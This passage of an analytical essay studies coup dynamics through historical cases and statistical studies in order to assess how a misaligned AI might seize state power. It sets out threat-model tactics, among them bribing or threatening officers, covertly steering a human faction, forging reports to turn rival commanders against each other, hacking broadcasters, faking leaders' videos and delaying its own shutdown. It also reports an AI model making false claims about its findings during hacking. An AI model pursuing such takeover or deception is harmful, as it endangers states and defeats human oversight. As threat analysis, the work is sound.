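
### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet coup attempt is the clearest case of a stronger side losing because it stopped believing it would win. On 19 August 1991 a committee that included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the state security service, announced that it had taken over from President Gorbachev, whom it was holding at his holiday home in Crimea. It sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, president of Russia, then a Soviet republic, organised the opposition from the Russian parliament building.

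On paper the committee had far more power than Yeltsin. Singh argues, as Orbach recounts, that Yeltsin's side overcame this by using misinformation to convince the public, the army and politicians that the plotters were decrepit old men without support, and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. A few tank crews did come over to guard the parliament, which made the claim of mass desertion easier to believe. The committee came to believe that claim too and called off its attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

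The battle account can't easily explain this outcome, because the stronger side never fought. The election account does better, since large crowds in Moscow opposed the coup and some soldiers sympathised with them. Nobody knows whether the troops would have obeyed, because the committee never gave them the chance to refuse. If they would have obeyed, Yeltsin won by creating a false belief that they would refuse, but if they would have refused, the committee judged its army correctly and the soldiers' own opinions decided the outcome.

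Either way, the committee had already lost the advantage that rank usually gives. Plotters normally announce that they have won and ask for nobody's help. Singh, quoted by the Kellogg Institute, puts their message as "We've already won". The committee spoke for the whole state, but within two days its opponents had persuaded people that it was only a faction and was failing.

### What an AI could offer an officer

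Other officers can imagine serving under a colonel who leads a coup, because he belongs to their army and may have trained with them. An AI that openly sought power would have no regiment or political party for an officer to join, and its promises would be harder to trust than his.

Even human plotters struggle to make their promises credible. Selectorate theory, one of two theories compared in Marcum and Brown's *Overthrowing the “Loyalty Norm”* (2016), holds that a ruler's supporters stay loyal partly because a challenger can't guarantee them a place in the next ruling coalition. A colonel's promise carries some weight because he will need people to run the army after he wins. If an AI could run the army without officers, as Davidson and his co-authors expect of sufficiently advanced systems, it would not need them. The more capable it was, the less reason an officer would have to believe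 its offer of a ministry. Its promises might be most credible while it still depended on people, but officers would know that this dependence could end.

This doubt could keep an officer from joining even if he were sure that the AI would win. Suppose he thinks the AI is equally likely to reward him, a gain of 2, or dispose of him, a loss of 10. Victory is then worth −4 to him on average. With the other values unchanged, his threshold for joining is 100%.

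Paying the officer in advance could solve part of the problem, because he wouldn't have to trust a promise. If he received something worth 5 to him before he acted, his threshold would fall to 55%. But he could keep the payment and report the offer, which would give the authorities evidence of the plot.

An AI that could credibly punish anyone who resisted might win over officers its promises had not persuaded. If resisting meant a loss of 20 and joining still meant an average loss of 4, the officer's threshold would be 41%. But if he expected the AI to treat everybody equally badly in the end, the threat would give him no reason to help it. Capozza describes the same limit for juntas.

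Officers would also have an unusually strong reason to unite against an AI. In an ordinary coup, both factions expect the army and the country to survive whoever wins, so officers can give way without losing everything. That is why fear of civil war so often leads them to back the likely winner. If they believed that an AI's victory would threaten all of them, giving way would no longer be the cautious choice, and rivals who had plotted against each other for years might cooperate.

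They might still give up if they became convinced that resistance was hopeless, just as Singh's officers were unwilling to waste their men's lives on a lost cause. The AI would then need only their inaction, not their loyalty. Convincing them would be difficult at first because no AI has ever seized a state. They would probably start out thinking its victory very unlikely, like officers in a country that has never had a coup. An attempt that failed in public would make the next one harder, as Little's model suggests, because every officer would know that the others had seen the AI lose.

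### An AI behind a human quarrel

All of this assumes that officers know an AI is making the bid for power. A misaligned AI would have a better chance if they thought they were choosing between two human leaders. Armies already contain rival factions, and Singh warns that plotters who claim to speak for "the military" are usually hiding a struggle inside it. If one faction used an AI for planning or intelligence, the AI could help that faction win while the faction's leader believed that only he would benefit. The other officers would then be deciding whether to back a general they knew, who offered the usual rewards, and the AI wouldn't have to promise them anything itself.

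An AI that summarised intelligence for two rival commanders might also try to start or deepen a quarrel between them by making each believe the other was about to move against him. In the threshold formula, a commander who expects his rival to purge him even if he stays loyal has little to gain from loyalty, so he would act at lower odds of success. Forged reports that other units had changed sides could push him further, as long as he could not check them.

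This approach has serious drawbacks for the AI. The AI needs a human leader with rank and followers, and a quarrel close enough to a coup for a small push to matter. Established democracies have few such quarrels. Commanders who have known each other for years may also talk and discover that they were told different stories.

If the favoured faction won, the general would hold power and the AI would still be his tool. His soldiers would have followed him because they trusted him or thought he would win, and they would have no such attachment to the AI. The AI would then have to take power from a president who had just organised a successful coup. If its role became known before then, both factions would have reason to unite against it.

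Winning over bystander units therefore falls under the middle verdict. A misaligned AI might benefit from their support by working through a human leader they would follow anyway, but it has little to offer them directly. It would have a better chance if it only needed them to stay in barracks, because an officer who can't tell what is happening already has a reason to wait.

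## Control of communications

Officers who can't tell which side is winning usually wait, so plotters try to persuade all of them at once that the coup has already won. For most of the twentieth century, they did this by broadcasting from the state radio or television station. Of the resources a coup requires, control of communications is the one today's AI systems are closest to having, because they can already break into computer networks and imitate officials. But a false announcement rarely fools people for more than a few hours unless soldiers back it up.

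### What a seized station does

Plotters who hold the station can tell the country about the coup and stop the government from using the transmitter. Singh thinks a broadcast matters more for the common knowledge it creates, since every officer hears the announcement and knows that the other officers are hearing it. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that he draws on the game theorist Michael Chwe for this idea.

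Suppose an army has 20 battalion commanders, each of whom will accept a coup only if he expects at least 15 of the other 19 to accept it. The plotters telephone all 20 with the same message. A commander doesn't know who else got a call, so he might give each of the others a 60% chance of accepting. He then expects only about 11 to accept, so he refuses, as do the rest. If he hears the message on national radio instead, he knows that the others have heard it too. He might then raise his estimate to 90%, or about 17 commanders, and accept. These numbers are invented, but they show how a broadcast can win support when private calls with the same message fail.

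The content of the announcement matters too. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that competent plotters claim both victory and the support of the whole military. According to the review of his book in War on the Rocks, plotters who spend their airtime on grievances waste it, and even a false claim of victory can bring about the victory it claims. Eschenauer-Engler recounts that in Libya in 1969, Muammar al-Gaddafi's group of junior officers announced that the armed forces had taken control. Only his group was behind the coup, but it succeeded.

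Generals can sometimes stage a coup without controlling a broadcasting station. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books including Singh's, describes how a coup can come out of a meeting of powerful people. A few of them confidently support it, nobody wants to be the first to object, and everyone then sees that nobody has objected.

Social media reaches more people than a telephone call but creates less common knowledge than a broadcast. Singh told On the Media that Twitter spreads information well but privately, and that it was too early to say whether social media would change how coups go. In April 2019 the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó announced an uprising in an online video, with a small group of soldiers behind him. Senior commanders stayed with President Nicolás Maduro, and the uprising soon failed.

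### The statistical evidence

None of the main lists of coups appears to record whether the plotters seized a broadcasting station, so there is no good worldwide estimate of how much seizing one helps. Eschenauer-Engler studied the related question of censorship, using 213 coup attempts by soldiers against autocracies between 1965 and 2010, of which 103 succeeded. She measured how hard each government had worked to censor the press and broadcasters in the year before. Where governments censored more, soldiers attempted fewer coups, and a smaller share of their attempts succeeded.

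Her explanation is that a government with practice in controlling the news can also control it during a coup. In Thailand in March 1977, plotters announced on the radio that they had taken over and ordered units to stay in barracks. Members of the ruling junta then went on air to show that they were still in charge, and the attempt collapsed within hours.

The link between censorship and coup success came almost entirely from coups that aimed to replace the whole regime. Censorship had no consistent effect on the success of coups that aimed to replace only the leader. This makes sense if plotters inside the ruling group can talk directly to the people whose support they need, while outsiders depend on public announcements.

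These results measure the government's control of the media before a coup, not the plotters' control during it, so they don't show that seizing a station works. Singh suspected that a state monopoly on broadcasting might help plotters, because they would have only one station to seize, but he had no data to test this. When Eschenauer-Engler measured media bias against the opposition instead of censorship, the link with coup success held only for coups against the whole regime. Her model also makes the doubtful assumption about past coups that weakens Qi's.

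Even a good record of seized stations would be hard to interpret. Plotters who reach a studio have often got past its guards, so they were probably already stronger than average. But some very weak groups go to the station because they can't take anything else.

### Four announcements compared

On the evening of 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 Civil Guards stormed the Spanish parliament and held its members at gunpoint. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. Soldiers occupied the state broadcaster for part of the evening but left without proclaiming a new government. The plotters told other officers that King Juan Carlos supported them, while the king telephoned the regional commanders to say that he did not.

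At about 1:15 a.m. the king appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the commanders to defend the constitutional order. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday. Singh's claim to On the Media that the king defeated the coup with this broadcast is a little too generous, since most commanders had stayed put for hours before it. But each commander knew from the telephone calls only what the king had said to him. After the broadcast, none of them could hope that the others still believed the plotters' story.

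Turkey's plotters made fuller use of the state channel, TRT. Shortly after midnight on 16 July 2016, soldiers made a newsreader read a statement on behalf of a council with no named members. Singh thought the statement lacked credibility, because viewers assume that a general who shows his face expects to win. Soon afterwards President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared by video call on the private channel CNN Türk, on a phone that the presenter held up to the camera, and asked people to go out and resist. GIJN's *What Makes Governments Resistant to Coups?* points out that he used FaceTime and Twitter to bring out the crowds after previously trying to keep strict control of social media.

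Rabinowitz argues in The Strategy Bridge that Turkey's failed coup is evidence against Singh's emphasis on broadcasting, because soldiers took over TRT, CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet* and still lost. But the soldiers reached CNN Türk only after Erdoğan had spoken there, which weakens her point. They had also failed to capture Erdoğan, and the chief of the general staff refused to endorse them even though they were holding him.

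Plotters in Gabon exploited the absence of President Ali Bongo, who was recovering in Morocco from a stroke he had suffered in October 2018. He looked so stiff in his New Year video that some opponents called it a deepfake, a synthetic video of a real person, though later checks did not show that it was fake. Before dawn on 7 January 2019, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang said on state radio that the video had deepened doubts about the president's fitness to govern, and he called on soldiers and young people to rise up.

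A few hundred people gathered near the station, but no other unit joined. A government spokesman told foreign media that the situation was under control. Bongo did not appear in person, but within hours the security forces had retaken the building, killed two of the plotters and arrested the lieutenant. A photo caption in The Strategy Bridge attributes the failure to the plotters' junior rank, though it misdates the coup to 2017.

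The fourth attempt took place in Benin on 7 December 2025. At least eight soldiers appeared on state television that morning, according to The Financial Express' *Benin government says armed forces foil coup attempt* (2025). They announced that a military committee under Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri had removed President Patrice Talon. The state television and radio signal went off and later came back, Africanews (2025) reported, and the government announced that the army had thwarted the attempt. Talon did not appear on television until that evening.

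The plotters of Benin's failed coup had more than control of the television, although a source close to President Talon called them a "small group of people who only control the television" (Vanguard, *Calm returns to Cotonou with Beninese coup plotters on the run*, 2025). They fought the Republican Guard at Talon's residence and took two senior commanders hostage (Vanguard, *Benin hunts soldiers behind failed coup*, 2025). International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) credits the government's victory to loyal troops, with Nigerian air support and French intelligence help. Vanguard's *Benin jails around 30 people, mostly soldiers, over foiled coup attempt* (2025) reports that French special forces also took part.

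| Attempt | Who claimed power | Who contradicted them | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1981 | Nobody on air, but plotters told officers that the king was with them | The king, on television | About seven hours after the attack on parliament |
| Turkey, 2016 | A newsreader, for an unnamed council | The president, by video call on a private channel | Within about half an hour of the statement |
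| Gabon, 2019 | A lieutenant, on state radio | A government spokesman, through foreign media | Within hours |
| Benin, 2025 | Soldiers on state television, naming a lieutenant colonel | The government, then the president on television | The same day |

### Why one officer in Benin believed it

A court case has since shown how the events in Benin looked to an officer outside the plot. At about 9 a.m. a lieutenant colonel wrote "Congratulations Mr. President" to Tigri in a WhatsApp group that included several other officers. Prosecutors later charged him with glorifying a crime against state security, and a special court heard the case in June 2026 (Tognon, 2026, *Bénin : Un officier poursuivi après un message de félicitations à Pascal Tigri*).

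Benin Web TV (2026) reports that he told the judges he had noticed suspicious movements early that morning and telephoned General Abou Issa, the army's chief of staff, and General Faïzou Gomina, the head of the National Guard. Neither answered. He then saw an armoured vehicle parked in his street and concluded that the coup had succeeded. He said he was on terrible terms with Tigri, who regarded him as a firm supporter of Talon. He feared that the vehicle's crew had come to arrest or kill him, so he sent the message to look neutral.

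A defendant has a motive to say that he was frightened rather than disloyal. But other reports support his central claim, because the two generals he tried to call were the commanders whom the plotters had taken hostage. He tried to check with them, as a careful officer should, but they could not answer.

The reasons he gave, as reported by Benin Web TV, do not include the television announcement. He seems to have relied on what he could see and whom he could reach. His account fits the other cases. The Turkish statement was anonymous and the Gabonese one came from a lieutenant, so neither gave an officer much reason to think that control of the army had changed. The Spanish plotters' story about the king was much more believable, but only the king could confirm it, and he denied it.

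### More channels and more reliable ones

Coup plotters could once silence most other sources of news by seizing one station, but people now have many sources. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2011) models how this change affects a government's chances of survival. The model covers citizens deciding whether to rise against a regime, but an officer weighing conflicting reports faces much the same problem.

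As in the global game of the previous section, a regime of strength θ falls if a share of people greater than θ acts against it. Here the regime knows θ and the citizens don't. The regime can pay to look stronger than it is by an amount *a*. News outlets give a weight *r* to the truth and 1 − *r* to what the regime wants people to believe, so their reports centre on

θ + (1 − *r*)*a*.

Edmond calls *r* the reliability of information. The quantity of information rises with the number of outlets. Each citizen reads every report with some random error, so more reports give him a more precise estimate of whatever the outlets are reporting.

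Suppose a regime has a true strength of 0.2 but pretends to have 0.6, and citizens act if they think its strength is below 0.5. All the outlets are obedient, so *r* is zero. With one outlet and a standard error of 0.5, about 42% of citizens get an estimate below 0.5 and act. The regime falls because this is more than 20%. With 25 outlets, the error shrinks to 0.1, only 16% act, and the regime survives. The extra news helps the regime because citizens' estimates cluster more tightly around the false 0.6. But if the 25 outlets gave half their weight to the truth, their reports would centre on 0.4, and 84% would act.

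This example holds constant the size of the lie and the point at which citizens act. In Edmond's model both adjust, and citizens know the regime is lying. They still can't fully correct for it, because regimes of different strengths lie by different amounts and citizens can't pool what they know. With enough outlets, every regime that could survive does so.

Edmond finds that increasing the reliability of information hurts a regime in exactly the situations where increasing the quantity helps it. Radio in Nazi Germany gave people more news, but from outlets that obeyed the regime, so quantity rose and reliability fell, and both changes helped the regime. A given percentage change in reliability has twice the effect of the same percentage change in quantity. If social media raises both by about the same percentage, it should therefore hurt regimes overall.

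This suggests that plotters gain little from controlling one station if viewers can turn to others the plotters don't control. AI could make news more plentiful and less reliable, which in Edmond's model helps a regime that influences every outlet in the same direction. But an AI working alone would be one source of false reports among many, and other people's false reports would often contradict its own.

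A second model, from Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin's *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, deals with coups directly and offers a reason why a dictator might tolerate a partly free press. Citizens may overthrow him if they learn that he is a bad ruler, but they may also come out to restore him after a coup if they learn that he is a good one.

In the model, a protest against whoever holds power succeeds with probability (1 − θ)E, where θ is the strength of those in power and E is what citizens expect to gain from changing who rules, or zero if they expect no gain. Suppose θ is 0.5 and E is 0.8 when citizens are certain that a change would be good. A protest then succeeds 40% of the time if they are certain. Suppose also that citizens initially think the ruler is equally likely to be good or bad, and that an officer close to the ruler has a position worth 70% of what he would gain from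 a successful coup.

If the press reveals nothing, citizens have no reason to bring the ruler back, so a coup is sure to succeed and the officer launches one. If the press always reveals the truth, the officer still removes a bad ruler but leaves a good one alone, because a 60% chance of winning is not worth the risk to his position. A free press therefore raises the ruler's chance of survival from zero to 50%. If there were no officer, a free press would lower that chance from 100% to 80%, because citizens would sometimes overthrow a bad ruler.

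When an officer with inside knowledge stages a coup, citizens take it as a sign that the ruler was bad and are less willing to defend him. Boleslavsky and colleagues conclude that the ruler then needs a freer press to protect himself, even if he is popular.

They compare Nikita Khrushchev's removal in 1964, which the Soviet public learned about only afterwards, with the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, whose supporters began protesting on the first evening. They also list Spain in 1981 among the coups that mass protests helped to reverse. Spain is a poor example, because most Spaniards stayed at home on the night of the coup and the huge demonstrations came after it had failed.

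Eschenauer-Engler's results suggest the opposite, since autocracies with freer media had more coup attempts. The type of coup may explain part of the difference. Boleslavsky and colleagues describe a palace coup by the ruler's own subordinates, and Eschenauer-Engler found no consistent link between censorship and success in coups that replaced only the leader. Her data also stop in 2010, before many people could make a video call from a phone.

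### What AI systems have already done

An AI that could take over a broadcaster's computers would not need soldiers to occupy the studio. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found that it could attack vulnerable networks in several stages and could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no earlier model had completed it.

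The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. State broadcasters and military commands presumably vary widely in how well they protect themselves. Developers have released newer models since April, so the result is probably a low estimate of what AI can do now.

Attackers have already used AI agents to get into government systems. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including government agencies, and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The model also made false claims about what it had found. Human operators could correct such mistakes, but an AI working alone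 would have to catch them itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without human instructions, but their target was a private company.

An AI that got into a network would probably still have to imitate somebody to be believed. People have been using synthetic voices and video to imitate others for several years.

| Year | Person imitated | Who received the message | What happened |
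|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | President Volodymyr Zelensky, appearing to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender | Visitors to a hacked Ukrainian news site, and social media users | Zelensky denied it in a video of his own the same day |
| 2024 | The chief financial officer of Arup, an engineering firm | An employee in Hong Kong, on a group video call | He paid out about $25 million and learned of the fraud when he checked with head office |
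| 2024 | Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister | US Senator Ben Cardin, on a live video call | Cardin grew suspicious of the questions and ended the call |
| 2025 | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress | The State Department warned its diplomats, and officials described the attempts as unsuccessful |

The 2022 surrender video was the closest to a coup announcement, because it addressed a whole army in its commander's name during a war. It seems to have changed nothing. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky was free to answer it. The video was also crude, so a modern fake would probably convince more people for longer.

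The Arup fraud worked because one person could make the payments on his own. Commanding an army involves many people who talk to one another, and one sceptic among them may be enough to expose a false order. The need to involve many people also limits an AI's greatest advantage, which is the ability to write thousands of messages, each suited to its reader. These messages may persuade individual officers, but each officer still won't know what the others have heard.

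### Why false messages do not last

An officer who doubts an order can call the person who supposedly gave it, on a number he already has, or drive to headquarters and ask. A president who is still free can also deny the order on another channel. A forged order has to pass all of these checks, each of which takes minutes or hours.

A false alarm in Hawaii suggests how long a false official message can go uncorrected. On 13 January 2018 a state employee mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the islands through the official alert system. The state's emergency agency denied it on Twitter after 13 minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. The governor later said he had been slow to post on Twitter because he didn't know his password. Many people believed the warning until the correction, because it had come from a source they trusted.

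Benin shows that plotters can block a check by seizing the people who would answer it. An AI without soldiers can't take a general hostage. It might be able to disrupt his phone, but he could still walk into an office or send a driver. A widespread phone failure would also alarm commanders and stop the AI's own messages from reaching them. Governments have also found that cutting communications has limits. Google's services were inaccessible in Egypt for five days from 28 January 2011, according to Edmond's paper, but President Hosni Mubarak still fell two weeks after the cut began.

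An AI might do better by making people doubt the president's real denial. Suppose an officer thinks the president is equally likely to be free or a prisoner. If the president is free, there is a 90% chance that a video of him will appear. If he is a prisoner, there is a 1% chance that a convincing fake will appear. If the officer sees a video, he can be 99% sure that the president is free. If the chance of a fake rises to 50%, the officer can be only 64% sure.

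Erdoğan's video call came when few people would have suspected a live fake. Gabon's soldiers treated a probably genuine video of their president as evidence that he was unfit for office, and some of his opponents thought it was synthetic. To be believed today, a president might have to appear in front of a crowd or beside a commander whom other officers know, which takes longer than a phone call. But officers who expect fakes will also doubt the AI's own announcements, such as a faked video of the president resigning.

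### Confusion without troops

A colonel with a regiment near the palace can use half an hour of confusion to take the building while other commanders are trying to find out what has happened. By the time they learn the truth, it may no longer matter. An AI with no troops could create the same confusion, but it would have no one to take the palace. If every unit waited, the president would still be there when communications were restored.

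Gabon's plotters were in almost the same position as an AI that could broadcast but had no soldiers. They had very few soldiers, and although they spoke to the whole country while the president was abroad and visibly ill, they lost within a morning. An AI's false broadcast would probably feature a more senior figure and a better script, which might gain it a few more hours.

An AI could still use confusion to deepen a quarrel between rival factions, but it would then depend on troops it did not command. Confusion could also delay people trying to shut it down, which might give the AI time to take control of machines that could act for it.

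A misaligned AI could therefore probably broadcast a believable announcement to a whole country by itself, at least where the broadcasters had weak security. Using that announcement to seize power falls under the middle verdict, because the AI would also need people or machines ready to act before anyone denied it.

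## Speed and the capture of the leader

Plotters who have confused an army must finish before the confusion clears, and many use that time to detain the ruler. Those who capture him win far more often than those who don't, though this is partly because strong plotters can capture him more easily. An AI could plan a coup faster than any military staff, but it could not arrest anybody by itself.

### Why hours matter

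When a coup starts, only the rebels know it has started. Their troops are awake, together and under orders, while most of the government's soldiers are asleep or far away. Before a loyal battalion can help, someone has to notice the attack, work out who is behind it and reach the battalion's commander. The commander then has to believe the news, assemble his men and drive them to the capital. The rebels' advantage is largest in the first hour and shrinks as each loyal unit arrives.

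The plotters' claim to have won also becomes harder to believe with every hour that the president is free. An officer who has been waiting for evidence may take the delay in capturing him as a sign that the coup is weak.

According to Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Luttwak's 1968 handbook on coups advised plotters to use surprise against the leader first, and warned that a single loyal formation could defeat them even if they outnumbered it. Matthews says he was the first to test the advice about the leader on worldwide data.

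None of the main lists of coups appears to record how long attempts last. Among the attempts described so far, Yoon's martial law lasted six hours, the Spanish coup less than a day and the Soviet one three days. These are famous cases, not a representative sample. They also can't show that speed makes coups succeed, because strength makes a group both faster and more likely to win.

The coup attempt in Niger in August 2026 lasted about a day. Gunfire and explosions began around midnight on a Friday at the capital's main airport, which contains a military air base (ABC News, *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, 2026). Soldiers also attacked the area around the presidential palace, but the presidential guard pushed them back, according to a security source cited in Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026). State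 television went off the air for just over an hour on Saturday morning.

The mutineers outnumbered the guards sent against them and held the air base for hours. They lost it after Russia's Africa Corps, which has an estimated 200 to 300 personnel in Niger, joined the fight on the ground and from the air. A European diplomat told reporters that some of the mutineers had been trying to rally units outside the city. If those units had arrived before the Russians intervened, the delay would have helped the mutineers. Delay helps the side with more reinforcements on the way, which is usually the government.

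### What plotters gain by holding the leader

A ruler in custody can't give orders, appeal for help or appear in public. Loyalists lose the person they would have rallied to, and military units that haven't taken sides learn that the government could not protect even its leader.

Mali's coup of August 2020 shows how plotters can use a captured leader. Soldiers seized President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, who had little protection, and made him resign on national television, where he asked viewers, "do I really have a choice?" The National Guard, whose job included protecting political buildings, guarded foreign embassies but otherwise did not intervene. Within days the officers had consolidated their power.

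Nobody could have thought Keïta resigned freely. The broadcast was convincing because it showed who was holding him, and he could not contradict it afterwards.

Capture doesn't always settle who will rule next. In April 1965 plotters in the Dominican Republic arrested the head of government, Donald Reid Cabral. Matthews uses the case to show how capture keeps other units passive, since most of the armed forces stayed out and the national police either joined the rebels or took off their uniforms and disappeared. But the coup then turned into a civil war, because many soldiers were willing to fight over who replaced Reid Cabral, though few had wanted to fight for him.

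### Matthews's study of 387 attempts

Matthews started from Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts. He removed a few self-coups and dealt with one North Yemeni attempt that the list had assigned to the wrong country. This left 387 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded.

He then used news reports, biographies and histories to find out what happened to the leader in each one. He counted a leader as captured if the sources agreed that rebels had detained him at any point. He included leaders who later escaped, because the plotters had some time to exploit the capture, and leaders whom the plotters killed in custody. He excluded leaders whom rebels surrounded but never held, because they could still act.

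To separate the effect of capture from other influences, Matthews used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once. He controlled for:

- whether a general led the coup, as a rough measure of the quality of the plan
- whether the country was a democracy
- the size of the armed forces and spending per soldier
- income per head and recent economic growth
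- whether there had been a revolution in the past three years
- the time since the last coup
- whether the Cold War was still going on
- the number of armed forces that the ruler kept outside the military's command.

With the other factors at their median values, plotters who captured the leader had an 84% chance of success, compared with 25% for those who failed to capture him.

Matthews also asked what prevents rebels from capturing a leader, and focused on presidential guards, which are small elite units that protect the ruler and live close to him. He counted only guards based in the capital that did not answer to the regular military.

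| Predicted chance | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Coup succeeds, without or with the leader's capture | 25% | 84% |
| Plotters capture the leader, without or with a presidential guard | 56% | 28% |
| Generals' coups capture the leader, without or with a presidential guard | 69% | 39% |

The results held in nearly all his further tests. He compared coups within the same country and the same year, replaced Powell and Thyne's cases with those from the Colpus list, and used a two-stage model to account for plotters who never attempt a coup because they expect a guard to stop them.

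The estimates about guards exclude attempts in which the leader was abroad, since nobody at home could have captured him, and attempts that the guard itself helped to plan. The second exclusion makes sense if the question is whether a loyal guard works, but a ruler who creates a guard can't know that it will stay loyal.

Niger's previous coup, in July 2023, was the kind he left out. President Mohamed Bazoum had cut his guard from 2,000 to about 700 and reportedly planned to retire its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, within days, according to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023). Tchiani detained him at home, which was easy because the home was inside the guard's base. A ruler's risk of capture is therefore higher than 28% if his guard has a fair chance of turning on him.

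### How much of the gap is cause

The gap between 84% and 25% probably overstates the effect of capturing the leader. Matthews counted a capture at any point in the coup, so his figures include leaders whom rebels could arrest because the defence had already collapsed. He also had no direct measure of how many troops the plotters had.

An example shows how large this problem could be. Suppose that strong groups make half of all coup attempts and succeed 90% of the time, while weak groups make the other half and succeed 10% of the time. Suppose also that capturing the leader doesn't affect the result, but that strong groups capture him in 78% of attempts and weak groups in 6%. Coups would then succeed 84% of the time with capture and 25% without it, the same rates Matthews found.

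The example needs an extreme difference between strong and weak groups, so capture probably has some effect. But his controls would not rule out the possibility that it has none, since a general's rank is only a rough guide to a group's strength.

Some cases bias the gap the other way. Nkrumah was on his way to Hanoi when the Ghanaian army overthrew him in 1966. He was too far away to organise a defence, so the plotters didn't need to capture him. Such cases raise the success rate of coups without capture, which makes capture look less useful than it is against a leader who is at home.

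The results on guards are better evidence of cause, because a ruler sets up his guard before the coup, so it can't be a result of who is winning. If capture caused the whole 59-point gap, halving the chance of capture from 56% to 28% would lower the plotters' chance of success by about 16 points. Guards and similar forces seem to lower success rates. But a guard also fights, and it may discourage bystander units from joining the rebels, so a lower success rate would not prove that preventing capture is the reason.

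Capturing the leader probably helps a good deal, though by less than 59 points. If researchers recorded the hour of capture, they could estimate the effect more easily by comparing coups in which the rebels caught the leader before any other force had chosen a side.

### Saigon in 1960 and Dhaka in 1975

Matthews illustrates the value of a guard with two coup attempts. In South Vietnam, Colonel Nguyen Chanh Thi and Lieutenant Colonel Pham Van Lieu tried and failed to overthrow President Ngo Dinh Diem. In Bangladesh, junior officers overthrew President Sheikh Mujibur Rahman.

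| Stage | Saigon, 11 November 1960 | Dhaka, 15 August 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the leader | An elite guard at the palace | No presidential guard, but a national militia of 30,000 stationed elsewhere |
| Early morning | Rebels converge on the city and the guard learns of it | Two army battalions enter the city by surprise |
| Attack on the residence | Guards barricade the palace and drive the rebels back | Rebels shoot two attendants and break through the gates |
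| Call for help | Diem's aides win over two divisions outside the city | Mujib telephones for help when he is already under fire |
| Other forces | Rebels hold the radio and army headquarters, but the loyal divisions surround them | Rebels besiege the militia's stations and keep it from deploying |
| Result | The rebels surrender and Diem stays in power | The rebels kill Mujib within hours, and the militia surrenders |

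Mujib's militia was far larger than Diem's guard, but none of it was at Mujib's house. Diem's guard could not have beaten the rebels alone, but it only had to hold the palace until loyal divisions arrived. Diem also helped delay the rebels by negotiating with them and promising reforms.

Suppose that rebels need an average of C hours to capture a leader, that relief takes an average of R hours to arrive, and that each could happen at any moment with a constant probability. The chance that the rebels get there first is then

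R / (R + C).

If loyal troops take 12 hours on average to arrive and the leader's unguarded house falls in one hour, the rebels capture the leader 92% of the time. A guard that can hold out for 24 hours on average cuts this to 33%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a guard of a few hundred men can matter so much in a country with an army of many thousands.

A leader's guard is much less useful if nobody is coming to rescue him. In November 1963 a larger group of generals moved against Diem. His guard held out through the night, but no division came to his aid, and the plotters killed him the next morning after he surrendered. In the formula, R had become very large, so capture was almost certain however well the guards fought.

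### Counterweights

Presidential guards are one type of counterweight, an armed force outside the regular military command that a ruler keeps near the capital partly to stop coups. Militias and militarised police can also be counterweights. The political scientist Erica De Bruin finds, in an article and a later book, that coups against rulers with counterweights are less likely to succeed. For the book, she compiled records of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

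There are two plausible reasons why a counterweight force could make a coup harder. Officers in separate forces seldom meet, so plotters may find it hard to coordinate. The counterweight may also fight the coup because new rulers often disband a force that their predecessor created. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) examined sixteen attempts closely and found that the second reason mattered more. This fits how an undecided officer would choose sides, since a guard who expects the plotters to dismiss him whatever he does gains little by joining them.

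But creating a counterweight can anger the regular army. De Bruin finds that the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a new one. She can't rule out that rulers create counterweights because they already expect a coup, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* points out. She finds the increase for new militias and intelligence services, but no statistically significant link for presidential guards or militarised police.

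Even so, favouring a guard for many years can cause resentment among other soldiers. Niger's guard has received the best equipment and the safest postings since Tchiani took power, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026), while other units take heavy losses fighting jihadists in the countryside. Soldiers from those units mutinied in August 2026, and the guard helped to defeat them. The guard's privileges may have given these soldiers a reason to rebel, though the mutiny might have succeeded if the guard had not fought them.

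For a ruler, the two effects could cancel out. If a counterweight cut the success rate of coups from 50% to 33% but raised the yearly chance of an attempt from 4% to 6%, his yearly risk of losing power would stay at 2%. Armed counterweights also make coups more likely to turn into civil wars. De Bruin (2021) concludes in *6+1 Questions* that the strategy may leave regimes less secure overall. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo was also unimpressed by how well it prevents coups, and wanted to see whether De Bruin's results on coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing.

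### What an AI could speed up

An AI could gather information, make decisions and send messages faster than human officers during a coup. It could read every report as it arrived and revise a plan in seconds, while a human staff might need an hour to work out which bridge a loyal unit had crossed.

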